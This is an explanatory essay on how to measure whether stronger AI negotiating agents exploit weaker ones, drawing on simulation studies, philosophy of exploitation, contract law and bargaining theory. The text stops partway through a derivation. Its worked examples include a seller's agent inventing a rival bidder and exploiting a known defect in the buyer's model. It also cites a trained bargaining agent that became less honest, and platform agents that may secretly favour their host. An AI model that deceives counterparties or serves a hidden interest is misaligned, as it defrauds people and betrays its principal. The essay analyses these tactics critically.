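# Measuring exploitation between stronger and weaker AI agents in markets

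## What are stronger agents said to be taking from weaker ones?

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone instead of only answering questions. It is now usually built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In a market, it works much like a human broker. It searches for buyers or sellers, compares what it finds, makes offers, answers counteroffers, and accepts a deal or walks away. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side of the deal is the counterparty. If both sides use agents, a whole negotiation can run with no human reading it.

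In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated such negotiations over cars, electronics and real estate. They gave both agents the retail price, and also gave the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost. They told the buyer's agent not to exceed its budget and the seller's agent not to go below cost, but left most of the haggling to the models. The buyer's agent made the first offer, and the two then took turns writing ordinary messages. After each round, a separate model classified the buyer's response as an acceptance, a refusal or a continuation. Thirty rounds without agreement counted as a refusal.

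Different models got very different prices for their principals. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that "Stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal." Testing this claim requires a unit for "better deal" and a measure of "stronger". Whether "exploit" is the right word is a separate question.

The question became practical in 2026. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States that the company says can "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Within weeks it topped the App Store (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026). Some firms already negotiate through agents. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to settle minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu,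 *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). On 4 August a US appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store. Manchon, in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (2026), treats the case as an early fight over who controls the shopper's decision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings, the stronger model got better terms.

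An agent may serve others besides the person using it. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne reports that MIT researchers distinguish between agents supplied by the platform that hosts the sale and agents that users bring along and control themselves. The platform has an incentive to make its own agent favour its own products. A shopper who overpays through such an agent may have a capable negotiator that is working for someone else. A study that attributed that overpayment to a weak agent would mistake a conflict of interest for a lack of ability.

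### One sale, in numbers

In a hypothetical sale, a seller has an item that costs $60 to supply, and a buyer values it at $100. Neither has another offer, so the seller would accept no less than $60 and the buyer would pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices. The $40 difference between them is the surplus, the total gain from the trade. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal, and the price determines how they divide the $40.

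A party's surplus share is the percentage of the surplus it receives. At a price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − 60)/40 and the buyer's is (100 − *p*)/40. At $80 each side gets half. At $92 the seller gets $32, or 80%, and the buyer gets $8.

| What happens | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $80 | $20 (50%) | $20 (50%) | $40 |
| Seller gets the better terms | $92 | $32 (80%) | $8 (20%) | $40 |
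| Buyer's agent overshoots its limit | $105 | $45 (112.5%) | −$5 (−12.5%) | $40 |
| No deal | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A party's outside option is what it gets if the deal fails. In the invented sale, both outside options are worth nothing, because without a deal the seller doesn't spend the $60 or earn a profit, and the buyer keeps the money and goes without. Outside options set reservation prices. If a dealer offered the seller $70, the seller would no longer take less than $70, the surplus would shrink to $30, and a price of $80 would give the seller a third of it instead of half. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) builds its example on outside options. The buyer can get a bag of rice on the open market for $2 and the seller can sell it there for $1, so a trade between the two creates a surplus of $1, which a price of $1.50 splits evenly.

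Shares are a better unit than prices or profits, which can make similar shifts look very different. Stanford HAI summarises the results of Zhu and colleagues like this: compared with deals between equally capable agents, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The second number looks seven times as bad. But put both into the invented sale, starting from $80. A price 2% higher is $81.60, which lifts the seller's share from 50% to 54%. A profit 14% lower is $17.20 instead of $20, which means a price of $77.20 and a buyer's share of 57%. The shifts are 4 points and 7 points. (The margins in the actual simulations were different, so the conversion illustrates the units and does not re-estimate the results.)

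### Creating, moving and destroying surplus

A more capable agent can change a deal in three ways, and only one of them takes anything from the other side.

An agent can create surplus by finding a trade that would not otherwise have happened. If the buyer and seller never meet, neither gains anything. An agent that brings them together creates $40 of surplus, and even at a price of $92 the buyer gains $8. LaMontagne gives the everyday examples of comparing insurance policies and finding a contractor, which are often not worth the trouble but become worthwhile when the legwork can be done for almost nothing. Better matching also creates surplus. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller's agent with a catalogue of similar products, several buyers, and too few messages to talk to everyone at length. Taking the first profitable bid can waste surplus in this setting,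 because that buyer might have valued another item much more. The agent got better at pairing buyers with products although its training rewarded only the seller's surplus. An agent can therefore increase the total surplus while pursuing one side's interest, but a better match does not determine who keeps the gain.

Surplus can also pass from one party to the other, as when a price rise from $80 to $92 moves $12 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total at $40. A weak agent can even accept a price past its principal's limit. At $105, the buyer loses $5 on the purchase and the seller collects more than the whole surplus. In 9,840 negotiations between agents, Liang and Xu found that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, compared with zero for the top tier.

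Whether a price transfers value, and in which direction, depends on the price it is compared with, so any claim of a transfer has to specify that comparison. Manchon recounts a test in which shoppers using the grocery service Instacart saw the same dozen eggs, at one Washington supermarket, at four prices from $3.99 to $4.79, and calls the gap value moving from shoppers to the seller. That may be right, but if the store would otherwise have charged everybody $4.79, the lower prices moved value from the seller to shoppers.

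The third effect is destruction. Suppose the seller's agent holds out for $97 until the buyer's agent gives up. The whole $40 is lost, and the seller's agent has earned its principal nothing. In the simulations of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed few deals, and models that balanced profit rate with deal rate ended with more total profit. In the invented sale, a seller who insists on $92 gains $32 per deal, so it must close at least 62.5% of its talks to match a seller who always closes at $80. A low deal rate in the simulations doesn't necessarily mean that value was destroyed, though, because some buyers had budgets below the seller's cost, and refusing them destroys nothing.

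Delay also destroys surplus. Liang and Xu multiply each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a $40 profit falls to $32.40 if the deal is struck in round three. Their agents took 2.98 rounds on average, where game theory predicts 1.25. Across the discount settings, delay, poor contracts and failed talks together used up about a third of the achievable surplus. The best models wrote better contracts but haggled longer, and after discounting they realised 65.3% of the surplus, against 65.4% for the weakest tier. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, which is sensible because a round between two programs takes seconds.

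Because these effects can occur together, a weaker side can end up with a smaller share and still be better off. Suppose a good is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller, and two weak agents settle at $80 when they agree but fail to agree in three talks out of four. The buyer gains $20 a quarter of the time, or $5 on average. If the seller switches to a stronger agent that closes every deal at $92, the buyer's share of the gains from a completed deal drops from 50% to 20%, but the buyer's average gain rises from $5 to $8. The seller's average gain rises from $5 to $32, so the buyer may still feel unfairly treated. The buyer comes out ahead as long as the weak pair would have closed fewer than 40% of their talks.

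In published simulations, stronger agents have little room to create extra value, so a lopsided split is mostly a transfer from one agent to the other. Agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations that Liang and Xu summarise, and in at least 97.5% of the trials in every condition that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran with untrained models. Contract quality did improve with capability in Liang and Xu's data, from 91.0% of the achievable surplus for the weakest tier to 98.9% for the strongest, before any discount for delay. On a $40 surplus, that improvement is worth about $3, while a price change from $80 to $92 transfers $12. But the experimenters had already paired the agents and made sure that a profitable trade existed, so they did not test search, where a capable agent might do the most good. The result may not hold in a market where agents also have to find each other.

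In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that higher capability raised both the joint gains and the amount stronger agents extracted from weaker ones, across more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

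### What "stronger" can mean

Researchers use "stronger" to mean quite different things. The simplest measure is size, the number of adjustable parameters in a model. Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of the Qwen2.5 model family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Zhang and colleagues instead used a model's score on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which and vote for the better one. That score covers everything people ask chatbots about, and bargaining is a small part of it.

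An agent can also use more computation on each decision by reasoning longer before it answers. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning separately from the rating and found that more reasoning did not reliably bring better bargains. This is useful to know because a buyer of AI services might well pay extra for more reasoning.

Special training can also make an agent better at extracting surplus. Liu and colleagues trained a seller's agent with reinforcement learning. After the agent bargained, a program computed the surplus it had won, and training made the more profitable behaviour more likely. The agent came to match or beat general-purpose models with around a trillion parameters at extracting surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly trained a small open model of 8 billion parameters, which became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller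 together, training shifted surplus to the seller and reduced the total.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that agents that knew both reservation prices got the smaller share of the surplus, although bargaining theory predicts that such a party can capture most of it. They used the same model on both sides, so that knowledge was the main difference between the agents, and the result held for all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller's agent that knew both prices averaged 29% of the surplus against a buyer's agent that knew only its own. That share corresponds to a price of a little under $72 in the invented sale. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more.

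Speed can decide who gets to trade at all. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where assistants choose among businesses' proposals, businesses that responded first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business with a faster server could win with a worse offer. Even the model that spread its choices most widely took the first proposal 60% of the time in one scenario and the third only 13.3%.

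These properties have to be kept separate because they call for different remedies and because comparisons of whole models mix them up. A larger model would not help a buyer who loses $12 to a faster counterparty. Two agents with equal public ratings may be badly mismatched if one has had months of practice at selling. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest tier consists of previous-generation models, two of which cannot reason at length, so a gap between tiers could come from age, reasoning or general ability. The ranking also fails across companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' top models. Instructions about how patient each agent should be accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the study's design produced, and a principal can change those instructions for free.

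## When is a one-sided deal exploitation and not ordinary competitive advantage?

The seller in the invented sale may well get $92 for the item by being patient or by lying. Either way, it takes 80% of the surplus and the buyer gains $8. Most people would call only the lie unfair, so the division of the surplus alone cannot show whether a stronger agent exploited a weaker one.

Consider four ways in which the seller's agent might have reached $92:

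- It was more patient. The buyer's agent wanted to finish quickly and gave way.
- It invented a rival bidder. It wrote that someone else had offered $91, and there was no such person.
- It kept quiet about a missed offer. Another shop was selling the same item for $70. The buyer's agent had overlooked this, and the seller's agent knew.
- It used a defect. The model behind the buyer's agent had a known fault: it raised its bid whenever the other side repeated a demand five times, however bad the demand was.

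In moral philosophy, exploiting someone usually means taking unfair advantage of them. The word also has an innocent use, as when a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, so they would classify the four versions differently.

### The price that competition would set

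In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer compared the actual price of a good with its fair price, which he took to be what the good would fetch in a competitive market without unequal information or undue pressure. At that price, neither party takes special unfair advantage of weaknesses in the other's decision-making or situation. Wertheimer claimed only that such a price may well be non-exploitative, not that it is just, all things considered.

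John Locke similarly thought in 1661 that a merchant may charge more for corn in a port with a famine than in one without, because the higher price is the going rate there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor if anchors usually sell for £100. This suggests checking a seller's agent by comparing what a buyer paid with what other buyers paid for the same thing at the same time. The agent would pass if it charged everybody $92 because the item is scarce, but not if it charged $92 only to buyers who use a particular model.

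The invented sale has only two traders, so a hypothetical market could produce almost any price between $60 and $100. With many sellers whose cost is $60, competition would push the price towards $60. With one item and many buyers who value it at $100, the price would rise towards $100. The next section covers how to choose a benchmark. For now, the benchmark is the even split at $80, which gives the seller a 50% share. The exploitation index is the stronger side's actual share minus its benchmark share. At $92 the seller's actual share is 80%, so the index is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points.

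Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, rejects the fair-price account, which defines exploitation as a departure from the competitive price. A very poor seller who asks a very rich buyer for an abnormally high price does not seem to exploit anyone. Nor does Senegal exploit Canadian tourists if its protective tariffs raise prices. Vrousalis also imagines a society with competitive markets where women are abundant and men scarce. Women work long hours raising babies, while men do little and earn high salaries. The men seem to exploit the women even though every price is competitive. These examples count against defining exploitation by a price gap alone. They are weaker objections to using the gap as one part of a test, which is all a measurement needs.

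Wertheimer's two conditions are also too strict as they stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the examples of professors, who make a living from knowing things that students don't, and of a person who forgot lunch and will therefore pay more for a sandwich. The first involves unequal information and the second involves pressure, but neither makes the price unfair. The strength and source of the pressure seem to matter, since it is worse to profit from someone who is starving or whose lunch was stolen.

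Surplus shares are misleading in another case from the same entry, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the trade creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker keeps 99.9% of it. Judged by surplus share, the hiker is exploiting the seller, which is absurd. Changing the benchmark does not fix this. If a bottle normally sells for $2, the seller's benchmark share is close to zero and its actual share is 0.1%, so the exploitation index is only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the price is 500 times the normal one. In the $92 sale, by contrast, the index is large, at 30 points, but the price is only 15% above $80. A study should report both the index and the price difference, because either one alone would miss one kind of case.

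### Taking advantage of weakness

Robert Goodin judges exploitation by the weaker party's vulnerability instead of the price. He describes it as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", which breaks a duty to protect the vulnerable. The duty applies whatever caused the vulnerability, so a worker left desperate by a recession has the same claim to restraint as one left desperate by an injustice.

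Benefiting from someone's weakness is not always exploitation. Vrousalis points out that surgeons earn their living from other people's bad livers, and gardeners from other people's neglected patios. He therefore adds domination as a condition, so that one person exploits another by benefiting from power over them in a relationship that treats them as a servant. In the standard example, a passer-by could rescue someone from a pit at almost no cost, with a $5 rope, but demands a million dollars first. Vrousalis thinks this is wrong because the passer-by has someone at their mercy and charges for it, regardless of how the person got into the pit or whether wealth in that society is justly distributed. A surgeon also has power over a patient, but a good surgeon uses it to help the patient act for the sake of health, which is a reason independent of the surgeon's power.

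On the domination account, an unfair price is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. Richard Arneson objected that it is hard to see what is wrong with profiting from a weakness if the terms are fair. A sandwich seller profits from hunger, and nobody minds unless the price or something else about the sale is unfair. The account would also seldom apply to sales between AI agents, because a buyer that can leave and lose only an $8 gain is not at the seller's mercy. It would matter more if the seller were the only supplier of something the buyer needed.

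Benjamin Ferguson considers a deal exploitative only if it is unfair and the gaining side believed, or ought to have believed, that its gain wronged the other. He adds the second condition because, if a fair price is an exact figure, nearly every deal misses it by a little, often without either side knowing who gained. Calling all of these deals exploitation would make the word useless and blame people for things they could not have noticed. People also seem to use the word for a combination of conduct and result. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, Ferguson describes a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

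Researchers can apply the condition without settling the hard question of whether a language model believes anything. They can check what information the agent had when it made its offer, and what the firm that deployed it knew. The phrase "ought to have believed" is useful because a seller who sees its agent earning unusually large margins from one group of buyers, and decides not to look into it, can't easily claim ignorance.

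### Can a deal that helps both sides be wrong?

At $92 the buyer gains $8. If the seller had chosen not to sell, as it was free to do, the buyer would have gained nothing, so it is hard to see how selling at $92 could be worse than not selling. Philosophers call the general principle the non-worseness claim: dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them, provided that there was no duty to deal, both sides benefit, both consent, and nobody else suffers.

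Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argued that raising prices in an emergency is not necessarily wrong, does not necessarily reflect badly on the seller's character, and should not be illegal. We don't usually blame people who stay at home after a hurricane, so it is odd to blame someone who drives in with generators and sells them at a high price to people who are glad to have them. Zwolinski (2009) conceded that this argument shows only that gouging is permissible, not that gougers are virtuous. Zwolinski (2012) also accepted that demanding a stranded person's entire net worth for a rescue is wrongful exploitation, because the terms are unfair.

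One reply is that the claim uses the wrong comparison. Vrousalis describes two people who each earn 5 units from common land. One encloses the land and hires the other, after which the encloser gets 100 and the worker 6. Both are better off than before, but they could also have received 53 each. In the same way, the buyer who pays $92 is $8 better off than with no deal but $12 worse off than at the fair price of $80. Comparing the deal with no deal shows whether the buyer was right to accept it, but judging whether the buyer has a complaint requires comparing it with a fair deal.

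That reply is incomplete without a reason why a seller who is free to refuse a deal must make any deal fair. Earlier critics pointed to marriage and parenthood. Nobody has to marry, for example, but those who do must treat their spouses fairly. Defenders of the nonworseness claim can accept this and deny that buyers and sellers have a special relationship of that kind. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, offers a better argument, using the example of a cake. If A bakes a cake alone, A may give B as small a slice as A likes. If A supplies the oven and ingredients and B does the baking, the cake belongs to both, so A may not decide B's share alone, even though A could have chosen a different baker. The right to choose a partner does not include the right to set the split. Kates applies this to sweatshop owners, who did not have to hire their workers but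 cannot treat the wage as a gift to them.

The cake argument gives the buyer of an ordinary good a weaker claim to a share than it gives a worker. Kates bases the worker's claim on joint production, and the buyer in the invented sale has not made anything. Without the buyer's $100 valuation there would be no $40 to divide, but wanting an item is not a contribution of that kind. Kates also says only that each side has a claim to some share, without saying how big, so the argument does not set a benchmark.

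The non-worseness claim is more convincing as a warning about remedies. A rule that blocked every sale at $92 could leave the buyer $8 worse off and protect nobody. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that a deal can be wrongfully exploitative even though outsiders should leave it alone. But Wertheimer noted that intervening can help the buyer when the seller has no competitors. If a rule caps the price at $80, the seller still makes $20 and will probably sell anyway, so the buyer ends up better off. If competition has already pushed the price close to cost, a cap ends the trade.

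### Three legal tests

Courts have had to decide when a one-sided contract is too one-sided, and they have rarely relied on price alone.

Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code makes a contract void if one party gets an advantage clearly disproportionate to what it gives, and gets it by exploiting the other's predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgement or considerable weakness of will. German courts also require that the party knew of the weakness and the disproportion and made use of them. As a rule of thumb, they treat a price of about twice the market value as a particularly gross disproportion. If the item in the invented sale is worth $80, that price is $160, far more than the buyer would ever pay.

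American judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute for sales of goods, grants this power without defining "unconscionable". Its official comment gives the aim as preventing "oppression and unfair surprise", not undoing the allocation of risks "because of superior bargaining power", which strongly implies that good bargaining is legal. The usual definition comes from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), in which a federal appeals court combined an absence of meaningful choice with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. Lawyers call these procedural and substantive unconscionability. California courts require both but let more of one make up for less of the other. Price alone can be the unfair term. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court ruled against a seller who had charged a couple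 on welfare $900 for a freezer worth at most $300.

European competition law has a test for excessive prices that applies only to firms with a dominant position. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about Chiquita bananas, the European Court of Justice said that a court should first ask whether the difference between the price and the cost of production is excessive and, if it is, whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The European Commission lost on this point because it had not properly established the company's costs. Both steps are easy to apply to the invented figures, since the price is 53% above the $60 cost and, in the version with the missed offer, 31% above the competing $70. But the test would not apply to a small shop with a brilliant negotiating agent, because the shop is not dominant.

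These legal thresholds are much coarser than a surplus share. In the $92 sale, the seller takes four-fifths of the gains, yet the price is far below twice the item's value. The same is true of any good whose cost is a large part of its value to the buyer, so an agent could take most of the surplus from thousands of people without making a single contract that a court would strike down on price.

### Outcome, process and vulnerability

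The philosophical accounts and the legal tests use overlapping ingredients, and three conditions cover nearly all of them.

The outcome condition, which is part of every legal test and of Wertheimer's account, is how far the deal lies from the benchmark. The exploitation index measures this distance in percentage points of surplus, and the gap between actual and benchmark price measures it in money. The result depends heavily on the buyer's outside option, as the version with the missed offer shows. A buyer who doesn't know about the $70 offer would pay up to $100, so the surplus is $40 and the index is 30 points. If the buyer knew about the offer, they would pay no more than $70, and the surplus between these two traders would be only $10. The seller's $32 gain would then be 320% of the surplus, which puts the index at 270 points against an even split. Researchers therefore have to state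 whether a reservation price reflects what the party knew or what it could have known.

The process condition concerns how an agent gets its deal. In a negotiation between agents, experimenters can count the false statements made by the seller's agent, because they have the transcript and know what was true. They can also replay the negotiation without a particular tactic to measure its effect on the price. If the seller's agent invented a rival bidder, and the price drops from $92 to $84 without that lie, the lie added $8. But removing the agent's patience would also lower the price, so a replay doesn't show which tactics are unfair, and someone has to decide that beforehand.

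The vulnerability condition is whether the weaker side could have known better or gone elsewhere. The ability to go elsewhere is measured by what the buyer would lose by walking away, and the ability to know better by what the buyer would have had to spend to find out. A buyer could easily have found a $70 offer on the first page of search results, but not one that only the seller could see. In United Brands, the court relies on this condition and does not examine the means the seller used, such as a trick, because a dominant firm's customers have few other places to go.

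Buyers should arguably bear some responsibility for their own weakness. Ferguson points out that if people must always go easy on the vulnerable, some will take risks at others' expense. Similarly, if sellers were never allowed to profit from a buyer's careless agent, people would have less reason to choose a careful one. This argument is much weaker if people can't tell careful agents from careless ones, because then they can't respond to the incentive.

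### The four versions compared

None of these philosophers wrote about AI agents in the works described here, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions. The last column gives the verdict that follows from the non-worseness claim, which Zwolinski relies on.

| How the agent got $92 | Wertheimer | Goodin | Vrousalis | Non-worseness claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patient | Exploitation only if a fair market price would be lower | Only if real need made the buyer hurry | No | Permissible |
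| Invented a bidder | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No defence, because a lie spoils consent |
| Kept quiet about $70 | Yes | Probably | No | A defence only if the buyer would never have found the other offer |
| Used a defect | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as consent |

Patience comes closest to being an ordinary competitive advantage. The official comment on unconscionability protects it, and no account condemns patience itself. Wertheimer's price test can still classify the result as exploitation, because a patient seller could not get $92 from informed buyers who could buy the item elsewhere for $80. That seems a reason not to apply the price test alone.

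Inventing a rival bidder is clearly wrong, but it may not be exploitation. On Vrousalis's account, exploitation requires the buyer to act because of the seller's power, and here the buyer acts because of a false belief. Vrousalis says robbery is a separate wrong that does not become exploitation just because the robber gains, and the same seems true of fraud. The law also treats the lie separately. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue over a landlord's allegedly false claim that someone else had offered a higher rent. A benchmark study should therefore record lies even when they barely change the price.

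The accounts diverge most over the missed offer. For Wertheimer it is a simple case of exploitation, because with equal information nobody would pay $92 for something on sale at $70. For Vrousalis it isn't exploitation, because the buyer had an exit and failed to use it. Commercial custom mostly supports the seller too, as shops do not usually send customers to a cheaper competitor. The non-worseness claim depends on what the buyer would have done without the sale, which neither trader may know. If the buyer would have gone without the item, buying it at $92 brought an $8 gain. But if the buyer would have kept looking and found the other shop, the sale left the buyer $22 worse off, and the premise that both sides benefit is false. An experimenter could test this by ending the talks and letting the buyer's agent search again.

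Older examples help least when a seller takes advantage of a defect in the buyer's agent. A person who sends an agent to buy a gift has not agreed, as a chess player has, to a contest whose whole point is finding the opponent's weaknesses. Wertheimer's wording about decision-making capacity fits the case closely. So does "lack of sound judgement" in the German statute, but the statute concerns a person's judgement, and the person here may have excellent judgement and a faulty program. The principal consented to let the agent bargain, but probably not to let five repetitions of a demand decide the price. A defect in a popular model affects everyone who uses it, so a seller who discovers one can use it on every such buyer. That is a good reason to treat taking advantage of a defect more strictly than taking advantage of a lapse by one careless human negotiator.

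### What Anthropic asked law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was consulting law firms about how an AI agent should negotiate for a person. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses being considered included haggling over purchases, customer service disputes and salary offers. Anthropic declined to comment.

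The company was considering how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and rules. Parekh (2026) adds in *The Art of the AI Deal* that the company was exploring "negotiation norms" for agents whose goals conflict. The Financial Times's sources were describing ideas under study, not adopted rules. A signed mandate would be useful evidence for the process condition because it would show whether the principal had authorised a tactic or the agent had come up with it alone.

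Anthropic's researchers have elsewhere compared AI agents with human intermediaries. Colliander notes that an American stockbroker must look for the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, together with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These requirements protect only the client. A certified agent that understood its client perfectly could still deceive the counterparty by inventing a rival bidder.

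Lawyers owe the other side limited duties. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment adds that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent, and that by convention a statement about the price a client would accept doesn't count as a statement of material fact. An agent under the same rule could hold out for $92, claim that its principal would take nothing less, and not mention the $70 offer, but it could not invent a bidder. The rule gives little guidance on the model defect, because repeating a demand five times is not a false statement, and human opponents don't automatically raise their offers on the fifth repetition.

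## What is the fair share against which a deal is judged?

The $92 sale scores 30 points on the exploitation index only because the fair price is set at $80. It would score 55 if the fair price were $70, and zero if it were $92. Every measure of exploitation subtracts a benchmark, even when nobody names one. For example, a study that reports how much more a strong agent earned than a weak one uses the weak agent's earnings as the benchmark for fairness.

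Let *v* be the buyer's reservation price, *c* the seller's, *p* the actual price and *b* the price that the benchmark would set. When the seller has the stronger agent:

exploitation index = 100 × [(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)] = 100 × (*p* − *b*)/(*v* − *c*)

When the buyer has the stronger agent, *p* and *b* swap places. The index is therefore the gap between the actual price and the fair price, as a percentage of the surplus. In the invented sale, each dollar of disagreement about the fair price changes the index by 2.5 points. A negative index means the stronger side took less than its benchmark share. A failed deal has no price, so it has no index.

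### An even split

The usual argument for an even split is that neither side can produce any of the $40 without the other, so if nothing else distinguishes them, neither has the better claim to it. Game theorists call this the egalitarian rule. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes the rule as picking the largest gains over no deal that are equal for all parties. The rule therefore assumes that one party's gain can be compared with another's. Gains are easy to compare in dollars, but the comparison may be wrong, since $20 may mean far more to a poor buyer than to a large retailer.

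An even split suits a one-off haggle much better than ordinary retail. Suppose an item costs a shop $60 and the shop charges everyone $70. A buyer who values the item at $72 gains $2 while the shop gains $10, or 83% of the surplus, so the shop scores +33. A buyer who values it at $200 gains $130, and the shop scores −43. Yet both buyers paid the same price, and neither bargained. To score zero with both, the shop would have to charge the first $66 and the second $130, the kind of personalised pricing people tend to complain about.

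The even split also doesn't account for what a party did to earn its advantage. Suppose the seller spent $10 on finding this buyer. That money is gone whether or not the deal goes through, so it doesn't affect the reservation price. At $80, the seller ends up with $10 after expenses and the buyer with $20. Subtracting the $10 from the surplus before dividing it gives a fair price of $85 and an index of +17.5. The same reasoning could cover the cost of a better agent, but it shouldn't cover money a seller spent on learning how to trick buyers.

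### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational bargainers should expect, and set four conditions for the answer. No other available deal may be better for both. Two parties in the same position must get the same. The deal must not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction. If the parties would agree on some deal, removing other deals must not change their choice. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. In the invented sale, a price of *p* gives a product of (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). The product peaks at $80, where it is 20 × 20 = 400, and at $92 it is 32 × 8 = 256.

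When each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to its profit, the Nash solution gives them equal profits, so the index is again +30. The result changes if one side is more afraid of losing the deal. Suppose the buyer's satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, so that it likes a certain $10 as much as an even chance of $40 or nothing. The Nash solution is then a price of $86.67, which raises the seller's benchmark share to 67% and lowers the index to +13.

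Whether the Nash solution should give risk-averse bargainers worse deals depends on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs notes that it can be read as a description of what bargainers will do, as Nash read it, or as advice to an arbitrator. Risk-averse bargainers quite plausibly do get worse deals, but that doesn't make those deals fair. For measuring exploitation, it would be better to compute the solution from money gains alone.

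The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 1975 drops Nash's condition about removing possible deals. It requires instead that a party not lose when new deals become possible, as long as the most the other party could gain stays the same. Each party then gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the invented sale each could gain at most $40, so the price is again $80. If a law capped the price at $90, the seller could gain at most $30 and the buyer still $40, so they would divide the surplus in the ratio 3 to 4, at a price of about $77. The Nash price would stay at $80, because the cap removes only deals that the parties would not have chosen.

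The proportional rule is more useful when the two sides have very different amounts to gain. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies it to statistical models that make predictions for several groups of people. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age, and predictions for the non-white group can improve about ten times as much. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best result gave the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement but left the white group worse off than a crude average would. Equalising the proportions gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. In a contract over price, delivery and warranty, one side could similarly have much more to gain than the other.

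Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, use the Nash solution as the target for AI negotiators. They built a model that proposes divisions and steered it towards a high product of gains, with each party getting at least its outside option. It reached 99% of the best attainable score on synthetic data, but 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. The product of gains is a sensible target for a designer, but it is a poor measure of exploitation because a lopsided deal can score the same as an equal but wasteful one. A deal at $92, which gives one side $32 and the other $8, has a product of 256, as does a deal that wastes $8 and leaves each side with $16.

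A weighted version of the Nash solution drops the requirement of equal treatment and gives the seller a bargaining weight *w*, which here is the seller's fraction of the surplus. Economists estimate such weights from records of deals. The weighted version is useful as a benchmark only if someone fixes the weight beforehand. Otherwise, one could choose *w* = 0.8, which fits the $92 sale perfectly and makes the index zero.

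### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash's solution leaves out. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1. Each has its own discount factor for a round of delay, *d*₁ for the seller and *d*₂ for the buyer, and a more patient party has a higher factor.

Say the seller proposes first and wants to keep *x*. The buyer could refuse and propose to keep *y* one round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* now, so the seller has to offer at least that much: 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same logic, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives the seller's share:

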